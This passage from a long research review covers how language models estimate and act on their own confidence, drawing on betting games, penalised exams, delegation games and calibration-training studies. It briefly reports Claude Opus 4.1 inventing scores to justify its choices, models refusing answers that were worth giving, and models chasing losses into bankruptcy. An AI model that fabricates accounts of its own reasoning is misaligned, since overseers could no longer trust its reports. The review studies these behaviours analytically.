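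Barkan and colleagues wanted every job to have a one-in-two chance of being solvable. They used 271 problems that every model had solved in earlier tests and 193 that every model had failed. For two models released after this set was built, the researchers replaced the problems that didn't fit. Each model worked through all 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of nine solvable or unsolvable jobs. Because every pattern occurs once, solvable and unsolvable jobs are equally likely after any history, so a model couldn't use its earlier results to predict whether the next job was solvable. It could learn from them that it was failing about half the time.

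The selection leaves out 676 problems that some models solved and others failed. Those are the problems where a model would most need to know its own abilities, rather than how hard a problem is for models in general. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether models act on a forecast than of whether the forecast draws on knowledge of their own abilities.

GPT-4.1 hardly reacted to its failures. Its average forecast and the share of jobs it accepted were about the same at the ninth job as at the first, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. Its average forecast also fell, but much less, and it remained highly overconfident. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all of them.

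Barkan and colleagues told the models to decline any job they weren't confident about, and added that accepting a job and failing "indicates that you were overconfident". Sonnet 3.5 might have been following these instructions more than learning from its failures. GPT-4.1 had the same instructions, so the difference between the two models is real, but it could be partly a difference in how well they follow instructions.

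### Why declining more jobs raised profit

Oddly, Sonnet 3.5 did not get better at telling solvable jobs from unsolvable ones, and its AUROC stayed flat over the nine jobs. GPT-4.1's AUROC rose slightly, but the increase brought no gain.

The arithmetic of the game explains this. Half the jobs are solvable, and each of those that the agent accepts adds a dollar. The other half are hopeless, and each of those it accepts subtracts a dollar. So:

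expected profit per job = 0.5 × (share of solvable jobs accepted − share of unsolvable jobs accepted)

An agent that accepts every job earns 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. An agent that declines every job, or tosses a coin for each one, also earns zero. A perfect agent earns 0.5. Declining more jobs therefore raises profit only if the agent declines more of the hopeless jobs than of the solvable ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all jobs are solvable and that an agent earns a dollar for each accepted job it solves and loses a dollar for each it fails. The agent forecasts a 90% chance of success for 65% of the solvable jobs and 35% of the unsolvable ones, and 70% for the rest. Its forecasts average 80%, so it is badly overconfident, and its AUROC is a modest 0.65. If it accepts every job with a forecast above 50%, it accepts them all and earns nothing on balance. If it accepts only jobs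 with forecasts above 80%, it earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.15 dollars per job offered. Its overconfidence and AUROC stay the same because its forecasts have not changed. It earns more because the stricter threshold uses the ranking already in those forecasts.

The agent could make the same choices, and the same money, by lowering all its forecasts by 30 points and keeping its threshold at 50%, so profit alone can't show whether an agent has changed its beliefs or its willingness to act on them. Barkan and colleagues have explained their result both ways. They attribute it to reduced overconfidence in the abstract of the full paper, but in a conference abstract of the same work, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, they wrote that the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved "by increasing their risk aversion".

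Sonnet 3.5's average acceptance rate fell much further than its average forecast. This could have happened because the model raised its threshold for accepting jobs. It could also have happened with a fixed threshold if most forecasts started just above it, because a drop of a few points would then have pushed many of them below it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the threshold at the first job with the threshold at the ninth.

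### Were the choices rational?

Barkan and colleagues concluded that every model chose roughly rationally, given its forecasts. The break-even chance of success is 50%, so accepting is rational for a model that forecasts an 80% chance, even if that forecast is wrong.

To check this, the researchers first tested whether each model accepted jobs with forecasts above some cut-off and declined those below it. They let the cut-off vary with how much the model had won or lost so far, choosing the one that best fit its decisions at each level. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all the decisions. The researchers then calculated how much each model would have to value each extra dollar for its cut-offs to make sense. Every model came out as preferring more money to less and as risk-averse, meaning it turned down some bets that were favourable by its own forecasts.

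The first result is informative, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a model that accepts almost every job will fit a very low cut-off almost perfectly, regardless of its estimates for individual jobs.

The second step adds little, because the calculation cannot produce a model that prefers less money. At the cut-off p, a rational agent with w dollars is indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars, then

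p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Rearranging this shows that the next dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the last one. That ratio is positive for any cut-off between 0 and 1, so the method will always find that the model places a positive value on more money. The ratio is below one whenever the cut-off is above 50%, so "risk-averse" here means that the model accepted only when the forecast was above 50%.

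A simpler explanation than these attitudes to money is that the model discounts its own forecasts. If its 80% forecasts come true about half the time, it is sensible to wait for 80% before accepting an even bet. If attitudes to money alone explained a constant cut-off of 80%, each dollar would be worth a quarter of the one before, and the sixth would be worth about a thousandth of the first, which is implausible for such small sums.

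Which explanation is right depends on what the stated percentage represents. The finding that the models chose rationally assumes that the percentage is the belief they acted on. But the models wrote the forecast and the decision in one line, forecast first, so a model already inclined to accept could have produced a number to match. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from what guides the decision, but they take the close match between stated confidence and decisions as evidence that it doesn't. That evidence is weaker if stated confidence partly expresses an intention to go ahead. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that it does. In that experiment, models answered a question and rated their confidence, then chose in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings were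 more closely tied to that choice than to whether the answer was right.

### When the stakes change

The payoffs in the nine-job game never changed, so it could not show whether models adjust to them. A good decision-maker should. Say that a right answer earns a, a wrong answer costs b, and refusing earns r. With a chance p of being right, answering is worth p × a − (1 − p) × b on average. That is more than r when

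p > (b + r) / (a + b)

| Right answer earns | Wrong answer costs | Refusing earns | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 89% |

The third row might describe a coding agent that can hand a bug to a human engineer. If it does, the company still gets most of the benefit of a fix, minus the engineer's time, so the agent should be pickier about which bugs it attempts than if the bugs it declined stayed unfixed.

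Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested whether models move their threshold in this way. They used four-option multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams (MedQA), 57 subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). They told each model what it would gain or lose by answering, said that refusing earned zero, and asked it to score as high as possible. The table shows how often three models refused to answer the GPQA questions.

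| Right / wrong | Chance needed | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | Never worth answering | 7% | 42% | 6% |
| +1 / −8 | 89% | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| +1 / −4 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| +4 / −1 | 20% | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| +8 / −1 | 11% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| +1 / 0 | Always worth answering | 1% | 2% | 2% |

All three models answered far too often when mistakes carried a high penalty. In the top row, a right answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, so there is no reason to answer any question. GPT-4o still answered 93% of them, and judging by its scores, it gets about 52% of the questions right. When each mistake lost eight points, it answered 94%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet adjusted how often it answered much more than the other models did, but not nearly enough.

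The models also refused too often when wrong answers carried little or no penalty. In the bottom three rows, even a blind guess with a 25% chance of being right is worth making, yet the models refused up to 6% of the time. This is a much smaller problem than answering too often, though Wu and colleagues present the two as counterparts. Some refusals occurred even when there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so the penalty can't explain all of them. Across the six models in the full experiment, stating the rewards and penalties and allowing refusals lowered the average GPQA score only from 0.410 to 0.400 in the +8 / −1 condition, on a scale where 1 means every answer was right.

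The models could calculate whether a gamble was worth taking. When Wu and colleagues replaced the exam question with four boxes, one of which held a prize, the same three models declined to open a box at least 93% of the time in the losing conditions and almost always opened one when the odds were good. A later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* reports that, in samples of the models' reasoning read by the researchers, 95 of 100 responses to the box game worked out the expected gain or loss, compared with only 4 of 100 responses to exam questions.

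In one response, a model was 95% confident and faced a penalty of eight for a wrong answer. The expected value of answering was 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, so it should have answered. Instead it noted that the penalty was large, decided that "the potential loss outweighs the potential gain", and refused.

The box game is also easier because the question includes the chance of success. It shows that models can use a probability they are given, but not that they can come up with a good estimate themselves.

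### Splitting the decision into steps

Wu and colleagues tried to fix this by splitting the decision into three requests. In the first, the model answers the question without being told the payoffs. In the second, it sees its answer and states its confidence. In the third, it sees the answer, the confidence and the payoffs, and decides whether to submit or refuse. The table gives the average scores of six models when the penalty for a wrong answer is eight.

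| Exam | Payoffs not mentioned | Payoffs stated | Three separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.41 | −0.36 | 0.01 |
| MedQA | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| GPQA | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |

The large improvement depended on requesting the three steps separately. Asking for all three in a single prompt did not reliably help. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also scored much better on GPQA with separate requests, so these were still useful for models with extended reasoning.

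The remedy reduced the models' losses on hard questions, but they would have done better by never answering, which scores zero. On GPQA, all six models scored below zero even with the remedy, under a penalty of either four or eight, and so did the two reasoning models.

With separate requests, GPT-4o scored −0.05 on GPQA when the penalty for a mistake was eight, but −1.12 when the penalty was only four. This is probably because it rated its confidence in most answers between 80% and 89%, which is high enough to justify answering at a penalty of four but not at eight. Better reasoning about payoffs can't correct an agent's inflated confidence, and may make the agent act on it more consistently.

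The remedy made performance worse when the penalty for a wrong answer was small. GPT-4o mini's GPQA score in the +8 / −1 condition fell from 0.32 to 0.14, because the extra steps gave it more chances to refuse questions it should have guessed on. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse whenever a guess is worth making. This is sensible for an exam, but it means that whoever writes the harness makes part of the decision and has to know the stakes in advance.

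Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The models almost never declined to answer, however large the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. GPT-5 nano's confidence averaged about 51% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. With a penalty of ten, it should have answered only when it was at least 91% sure. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference to any model's behaviour.

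Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold formula to the models' stated confidence, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of ten or more, this raised GPT-5 nano's score from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale where −1 is roughly what an agent would get by answering everything wrongly. All ten models still scored below zero, so refusing everything would again have been better, and most of the benefit must have come from answering less. The researchers take such gains as a sign that models have more information about their uncertainty than they use, but that interpretation is too generous for this exam.

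The case is stronger on GPQA Diamond, a smaller selection from GPQA on which most of the models did fairly well. The formula helped all ten models there and left nine with positive scores. GPT-5 mini's average score over all the penalties, for example, rose from 0.25 to 0.32. Some of this gain, too, probably came from refusing nearly everything at the highest penalties.

These results seem to contradict the finding that models choose rationally given their forecasts. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of ten or more, only 12% to 62% of each model's decisions agreed with its stated confidence, compared with nearly all in the nine-job game. Much of the gap comes from how the two groups chose the confidence threshold. Wang and colleagues calculated the correct threshold from the payoffs. Barkan and colleagues used the threshold that best fit each model's decisions, so a model could consistently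 apply the wrong threshold and still appear rational.

The prompts also differed. The coding contractors were told to decline when unsure, while Wang's group told the models to "provide your best answer", which fits poorly with the option to abstain. The contractors also decided before doing any work, whereas the exam-takers were deciding whether to submit an answer. Withholding an answer may go against habits learned in training, but nobody has yet compared the two situations using the same model and the same payoffs.

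### Do agents swing between risk and caution?

The statement that AI agents swing between recklessness and timidity could mean that some models take more risks than others, that a model responds badly when the stakes change, or that an agent alternates between the two during a single run. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Models differ in how much risk they take. In the exam experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet faced the same payoffs. When answering could only lose points, one refused 7% of the questions and the other refused 42%. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested kept their position relative to the others across very different tasks. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also found stable differences between models.

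Copies of the same model, however, behave much alike. In a foraging game in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), risk preferences varied about half as much among 100 Llama-3.3-70B agents as among 764 people. A company that changes its model may therefore unintentionally change how much risk its agents take, and running many copies of one model won't average out that model's bias toward or against risk.

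When the stakes or the odds change, models' most common fault is reacting too little. The exam results show this for penalties, and the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which players see how likely they are to win and then decide how much to bet, shows it for odds. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that people raised their bets as the odds improved, while two of the models bet around 90% of what they had whatever the odds. In *Behavioural Signatures*, however, models generally became more cautious when they had more to lose, although they did so in different ways.

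None of these studies shows an agent switching back and forth between taking and declining risks within a run while the stakes stay the same. The closest evidence comes from experiments that follow an agent through a series of bets, and these mostly show its choices shifting in one direction.

Sonnet 3.5 grew more cautious during the nine-job game, but the published acceptance rates are averages over 512 runs and could hide swings in individual runs. If a model accepted every job until its first failure and then declined the rest, the average would still fall smoothly. But a model that chose only on the basis of its past results would earn nothing, because those results carry no information about the next job. Sonnet 3.5's profit rose, so it was at least partly judging the jobs themselves. However, there are hints that most models in the experiment became less risk-averse once they were more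 than two dollars down.

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models, most of them small, play a slot machine that paid three times the stake on 30% of spins. The models started each game with $100. A player loses ten cents per dollar staked on average, so the best choice is to stop at once. Each model went bankrupt in 0% to 3% of its games when the stake was fixed at $10, and in 5% to 72% when it could choose any stake from $5 to $100.

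When models could choose their stakes, the stake as a share of the balance rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. Part of the rise after a loss occurs because the balance has shrunk, which raises the share even if the stake stays the same. This effect alone produced a 10% rise in the fixed-stake games. The measure also counts every fall as zero, so a model that picked its stakes at random would appear to raise them after both wins and losses, and a model whose stakes swung up and down would look like one that kept escalating. The larger rise after losses still suggests that the models were chasing their losses.

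A follow-up with LLaMA-3.1-8B gives clearer evidence. The model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first stake, and in 85% when it could choose a new stake each round, with a $70 maximum in both cases. Lee and colleagues conclude that the additional bankruptcies come from the stakes the model chooses after a loss. Some must also come from playing longer, since the model usually stopped at its first loss when the stake was fixed at $70 but played about 16 rounds when it could change its stake.

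The models' goals drifted in a similar way. In a separate investment game, asking the models to set their own profit target increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models raised their target during play in nearly half of those games, so they no longer had a fixed point at which to stop.

The longest runs are in *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which had five newer models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each model played the 120-matchday season five times and had to bet at least a penny on each matchday. Every model lost money on average, and 6 of the 25 runs ended with nothing left. The benchmark is named after the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to stake given the odds and the chance of winning. A small error in the estimated chance can make the formula's stake much too large, so careful bettors stake only a fraction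 of that amount.

A few agents sensibly became more cautious as the season went on. One run of Claude Opus 4.6 cut that fraction from 0.25 to 0.15 after a series of losses. One run of GPT-5.4 worked out from its results that it had no advantage over the bookmakers, and bet pennies for the rest of the season. More often the agents noticed a problem and did little about it. In one run, GLM-5 kept losing even though it wrote three critiques of its own strategy that correctly identified why.

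In the experiment, Kimi K2.5 staked 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. The agent had written a correct function for calculating cautious stakes, but it kept making formatting errors when it called its tools and never managed to use the function. Grady and colleagues describe the bet as an accident, though it would look reckless in a list of stakes.

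## Whether choices draw on an internal sense of confidence

Betting well requires a good estimate of the chance of winning, but a model that puts this chance at 70% may not be drawing on an internal sense of confidence. It may be imitating its training text, in which people often write that they are 70% sure of something. It could also be basing the estimate on how hard the question would be for anyone, for example because it asks for the exact length of an obscure song.

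A model calculates information that could serve as a sense of confidence. When it answers a four-option question, it calculates a probability for each option before it writes the letter. It may put 95% on one option or divide the probability almost evenly among all four. The model has no direct access to these probabilities, which are produced in the last step of the calculation, but earlier steps may carry similar information.

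This internal signal and how hard a question looks often lead to the same choice, because questions that look hard usually are. They lead to different choices when a model is good at something most people find difficult, or bad at something that looks easy. An agent that goes by appearances will decline tasks it could do in the first case and accept tasks it can't do in the second.

### Passing the question to a teammate

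Animals can't report how sure they are, so psychologists give them a perception or memory test and let them opt out of any trial. An animal that mostly opts out of the trials it would have failed may be monitoring its own uncertainty. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Ackerman (2025) adapted this method to 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

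In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model first takes a test alone to establish which questions it gets right. Ackerman then gives it a record of 50 other questions from the same set, showing the model's own answers, without marks, and whether a fictitious teammate got each question right. For each new question, the model either answers or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%. The model never has to state its confidence, so imitating the way people talk about confidence doesn't help.

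The questions came from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, and SimpleQA, a collection of obscure factual questions. GPQA is multiple-choice and SimpleQA asks for short written answers, so Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA to separate the effect of subject from that of format. Neither subject nor format made a significant difference.

A model could still play well by passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore measured the correlation between a model's choices and its earlier results after controlling for several visible features, including the subject, the question's length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for GPQA, human experts' difficulty ratings. Where possible, he also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

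Many models still showed a significant correlation, and newer models tended to do better, but the highest correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3. Ignoring the controls, a model would show a correlation of 0.3 if it could answer half the questions correctly and chose to answer 65% of those and 35% of the rest.

The figure is low partly because a single earlier result is a poor measure of what a model knows, since some right answers are lucky guesses. Ackerman therefore ran a second analysis on the multiple-choice questions, using only models whose token probabilities were available. He compared each choice with the entropy of the model's earlier answer, which measures how evenly the model had spread its probability over the options. Most of these models passed more often when entropy was higher, and the strongest correlation was nearly 0.5. The probability of a model's top answer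 was a mediocre predictor of whether that answer was right, with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75, so even a model that used it perfectly would have made many bad choices.

These correlations could also arise without the model assessing its confidence. A model in the game replies with either an answer or a symbol for passing, so if it strongly favours option B, the letter B may be a more likely output than the passing symbol. Ackerman tested this on some of the more successful models by first asking them only whether to answer or pass, then showing them the question again if they chose to answer. The correlation with entropy shrank but generally remained. This two-step version is the better guide for agents, because an agent deciding whether to take on a bug isn't choosing between outputting a finished patch and declining.

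### Limited resolution and dependence on context

Ackerman describes the ability as limited in resolution, and it rarely improved team scores. A model with useful self-knowledge should raise the team's score above what the better of the two players would get alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases the team did substantially worse than the better player would have done alone.

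The ability also depended on context, and few models showed it on all four question sets. When models chose to answer a question during the game, their answer differed from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time, although the game gave them no reason to change it. If the wording of a prompt can change answers that often, it can probably change a model's confidence too.

Habits from training also interfered with these choices. Some models were biased against passing even when the teammate had got all 50 questions right, and OpenAI's models were biased towards answering in all but one of the conditions Ackerman tested. Grok 3 tended to pass instead. It passed on a question about the video game Terraria even though it noted that its teammate had got only 5 of 50 right, and it gave 16 May 2011 as the answer it would have chosen. It had given the same answer in the earlier test, with a probability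 of 0.74.

The visible features of a question often influenced the choice at least as much as the internal signal did. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted passing did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models passed more often on questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those.

Models' explanations of their choices did not help show what they relied on. Claude Opus 4.1 never saw grades for its 50 answers, yet it once wrote that it had got 11 right and should therefore pass, and another time that it had got 32 right and should therefore answer. It seems to have made up a score to suit each decision.

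Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were. Their stated confidence depended more on the look of the question, and less on entropy, than their choices in the game did. Similarly, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones on two multiple-choice sets with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated on a ten-step scale. So a model's stated confidence loses some of the information about correctness that its token probabilities contain.

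All of this evidence is correlational, so an unmeasured feature of the questions could explain some of it. Experiments that change a model's internal confidence signal while keeping the questions the same are a stronger test, because surface cues can't explain the results. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activity along a direction linked to confidence, and the model changed how often it declined to answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to the change in the model's confidence and 26% to a change in its policy for declining. *Reported Confidence* describes a similar intervention on Gemma 4 with a similar result. These interventions do not show how much models rely on the signal when it is not being altered, and Ackerman's modest correlations are the better guide to that.

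### Predicting one's own answer

Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model knows which answer it would give to a question, rather than whether it knows it can answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and is told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It must then choose a different answer without seeing the old one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered and avoid that.

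Models change some answers anyway, so Ackerman ran a comparison, telling them only that the earlier response had been lost. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the comparison and 50% in the game, it has improved by 30 of a possible 80 percentage points, so its score is 0.375. Many of the newer models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

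A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its answers more erratic. Random choice doesn't fit the results, because models did better than chance on questions they had really got wrong. Picking implausible options doesn't fit most models. When a model changes its answer, three options remain, so a random pick would match its original second choice a third of the time. According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, GPT-4o switched to its second choice in 73% of its changes on factual questions and 44% on science questions.

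Erratic answers are harder to rule out, since noise would also tend to push a model towards its second choice. Grok 3's probabilities were more spread out in the game than in the original test, which fits with noisier answers. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 still showed success on both multiple-choice sets after all the checks.

Oddly, models were more likely to change an answer they had been unsure of, whereas a person retaking a test would find it easiest to avoid the answers they were sure they had given. Being told of a mistake may make a model less likely to give whichever answer it favours, so that it switches only if its preference was weak. That would require much less self-knowledge than predicting its own answer and then avoiding it, although it doesn't obviously explain why the GPT models' probabilities did not become more spread out.

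### What training to forecast teaches a model

If models make poor use of their internal signal, training might help. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without writing out any working. The researchers then tested the predictions on topics excluded from training.

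Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the researchers asked the untrained models for a percentage but read the trained models' forecasts from a small component added to the network.

Yax and colleagues then examined what the forecasts followed. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its consistency measures how strongly it favours any one option, right or wrong:

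consistency = 1 − (entropy of the model's answer probabilities) / (largest possible entropy)

A model that always gives the same answer scores 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0. For example, one arithmetic question is 48,213 × 87, with four options that differ only in their middle digits. The right answer is 4,194,531, and one wrong option is 4,194,831. The probabilities below are invented.

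| How the model answers | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on 4,194,531, 1% on each other option | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on 4,194,831, 1% on each other option | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

A forecast based on consistency is the same for the first two rows, although the model is nearly always right in one and nearly always wrong in the other. It also rates the confident mistake as more likely to be right than the blind guess, when the blind guess is much more likely to be right.

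The trained models made this kind of mistake on unfamiliar topics. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its forecasts on held-out medical topics such as ophthalmology had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It gave high forecasts for many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong answer. It also never forecast less than 25%, the expected score from guessing, though its accuracy on many questions was lower.

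When Yax and colleagues trained the same model on arithmetic instead, its forecasts followed accuracy almost perfectly on the held-out questions, with a correlation of 0.99. But those questions were multiplications by a single digit, and the training set contained multiplications by larger numbers, so the test was close to the training. When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on medicine or academic subjects, the forecasts again followed consistency. Across all the datasets, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely the forecast matched consistency rather than accuracy.

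Yax and colleagues compare the model's accurate forecasts on questions close to its training data to what an outside observer could learn by watching it work, because the model has learned its own record on certain kinds of question. Forecasts based on consistency are less accurate but more introspective. They draw on the model's own state, which is why they carry over to new subjects. The consistency pattern remained when the researchers read the forecast from the middle of the network instead of the end, so it does not come merely from copying the final answer probabilities. People may do something similar, as the paper cites a 2021 experiment in which people's confidence about what they saw reflected the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

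A model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, which limits what calibration training can achieve. Suppose 80% of the answers a model gives with near-total consistency are right, and nothing inside the model distinguishes them from the other 20%. The best forecast for each of those answers is 80%. Like agent B's forecasts in the earlier example, these would be perfectly calibrated but no help in finding the wrong answers. They would also be too high in a new subject where the model has more misconceptions. Training on that subject could correct the average, but an agent's users can't supply marked examples of every kind of work in advance.

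The problem is smaller for more competent models, whose firm answers are more often right. It may also be smaller for models that can check their work. The ten models had to answer 48,213 × 87 immediately, while an agent could calculate it on a computer.

### Letting a harness act on the signal

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* describes a harness that acts on a model's forecasts without changing the model. The model first forecasts, without any working, how likely it is to solve a problem. It then attempts the problem, rates its confidence in the result and gives a reason. The harness applies a rule, fitted to 100 other problems, to the two ratings to either accept the answer or have the model try again, up to four attempts in total.

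Each new attempt starts with the earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not the earlier working, because that working might lead the model into the same mistake. If there is more than one attempt, a fresh copy of the model compares them and picks one, with access to the working but not the ratings.

The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this harness on 1,859 problems in science, programming and reasoning about images.

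| Method | Problems solved | Average attempts | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Four attempts, which the model combines | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness solved more problems than the fixed four attempts at little more than half the cost. It gained 8.6 points over a single attempt, but one should not credit all of that to self-knowledge, because it also cost nearly three times as much. Four attempts without confidence ratings gained 5.3 points.

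### Is the fault in monitoring or control?

The paper's title attributes the problem to control, meaning how models act on their confidence. The researchers asked nine models to rate their confidence on 100 problems and compared the ratings with the length of each model's reasoning. Models generally got more answers right when their confidence was higher, but they did not reliably reason for longer when it was low.

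The length of a model's reasoning is a weak test of whether its confidence controls its effort. The model gives its second rating after it has finished, so that rating could not have guided the reasoning. The first rating could have, but a model that expects to fail may be right not to spend long on the problem. Anthropic's models also often reasoned less when they were confident, which looks like sensible control of effort.

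The nine models' monitoring was also less sound than the paper's title implies. After an attempt, every model's ratings ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance, with AUROCs from about 0.66 to 0.87. But only Sonnet 4.6 passed all the paper's checks on ranking and calibration, which is partly why the researchers chose it for the main experiment. Most of the others could rank their answers but gave ratings that were too high or too low overall, an error that a fitted rule can often correct.

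A smaller experiment with Sonnet 4.6 on 100 problems tested whether the ratings helped. A single attempt solved 44% of the problems, and the full harness solved 47%. When the harness ignored the ratings and retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, it solved 45.7%. Using the ratings therefore solved about one more problem in a hundred, a difference that could easily be chance. The ratings did help the harness decide when to stop. It had solved 77% of the problems it left after one attempt, compared with 43% when it stopped at random. The ratings were informative, but they may do more to save money than to raise the score.

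In the main experiment, the harness raised the success rate from 16% to 42% on problems where Sonnet's first answer had a low confidence rating, and from 36% to 55% in the middle group. The model had doubts about these answers and could often do better with another try, so its failure to retry unprompted was a failure of control. In the high-confidence group, the success rate went from 67% to 64%. A third of the first answers in this group were wrong, but their high ratings gave the harness little basis for retrying them. This was a failure of monitoring, similar to the confident mistakes that Yax and colleagues found.

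The ratings also barely changed between attempts at the same problem. Their typical spread was 0.048 within a problem, compared with 0.27 across problems, and choosing the highest-rated attempt solved no more of the 100 problems than making a single attempt. A rating that stays almost the same whether the answer is right or wrong is mostly a judgement about the problem. The ratings could come from internal uncertainty or from how hard the problem looks, and the harness experiment had no controls like Ackerman's to separate the two.

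The title is therefore about half right. Models do fail to act on their internal uncertainty, as the exam experiments with penalties also showed, but better control would not help when that uncertainty is absent.

### From short questions to long tasks

None of these studies tested agents on long tasks, and some of their results apply to such tasks better than others. The finding most likely to hold is that a model can be confidently and consistently wrong. An agent that misunderstands a codebase may write much the same faulty patch every time, and its confidence would be high for the same reason as in the multiplication example. This may contribute to the overconfidence measured on coding tasks. However, a coding agent can run its patch and find out that it fails.

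The internal signal is harder to use in longer tasks such as fixing bugs. On a multiple-choice question, the spread of probability over four letters is a fair measure of the model's doubt. A bug fix involves thousands of tokens, and two patches can differ in almost every line and both work, so uncertainty about the next token may only reflect a choice between equally good wordings. Extended reasoning also makes the signal harder to study. In Ackerman's games, models with reasoning mode on put nearly all their probability on one option by the time they answered, which left little variation to analyse.

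Researchers could measure an agent's consistency by running the same task many times and comparing the results, but this is impractical for every bug in an agent's queue. To estimate its consistency from a single run, the agent would need some internal trace of how differently the run might have gone, and nobody has shown that such a trace exists for long tasks.

The Delegate Game would be easy to adapt for agents. For example, an agent could receive a series of bug reports and the record of a colleague who fixes 40% of such bugs, then choose which to attempt and which to leave to the colleague. Hidden tests would check the patches, and repeated attempts at every bug would show which ones the agent could usually fix. Researchers could then test whether the agent's choices still tracked its own abilities after controlling for report length, bug type and programmers' ratings of difficulty.

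## Choosing problems under a fixed token budget

In the Delegate Game and the nine-job game, a model decides about one task at a time, and accepting a task never uses up tokens it needs for another. An agent with forty bug reports and enough tokens for fifteen serious attempts has to compare the bugs. Even a bug it would certainly fix can be a poor choice if the same tokens would fix five others.

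*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Dipta, 2026) tests whether models can make this comparison before they start work. The benchmark was released in May 2026 and revised in November.

### How the test works

Al Nazi and Dipta first had each model attempt every problem once, in a separate session, and recorded whether the answer was right and how many tokens it took. They then divided the problems into pools of about 30 and gave the model a budget for each pool, set as a fraction of the tokens it had used on those problems in this baseline run. The fraction was one half in the main experiment. Models that had used more tokens therefore got larger budgets, but no model had enough tokens to repeat all its baseline work.

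Next, the model receives the budget and the text of every problem in the pool, but not its baseline results or token use. It returns one ordered list of the problems it would attempt, with a token allowance for each, and can't change the list afterwards. Every problem is worth one point, because point values that rose with difficulty would have revealed which problems were hard.

The researchers use the baseline records to calculate what the model's plan would have achieved under two rules, without having the model carry it out.

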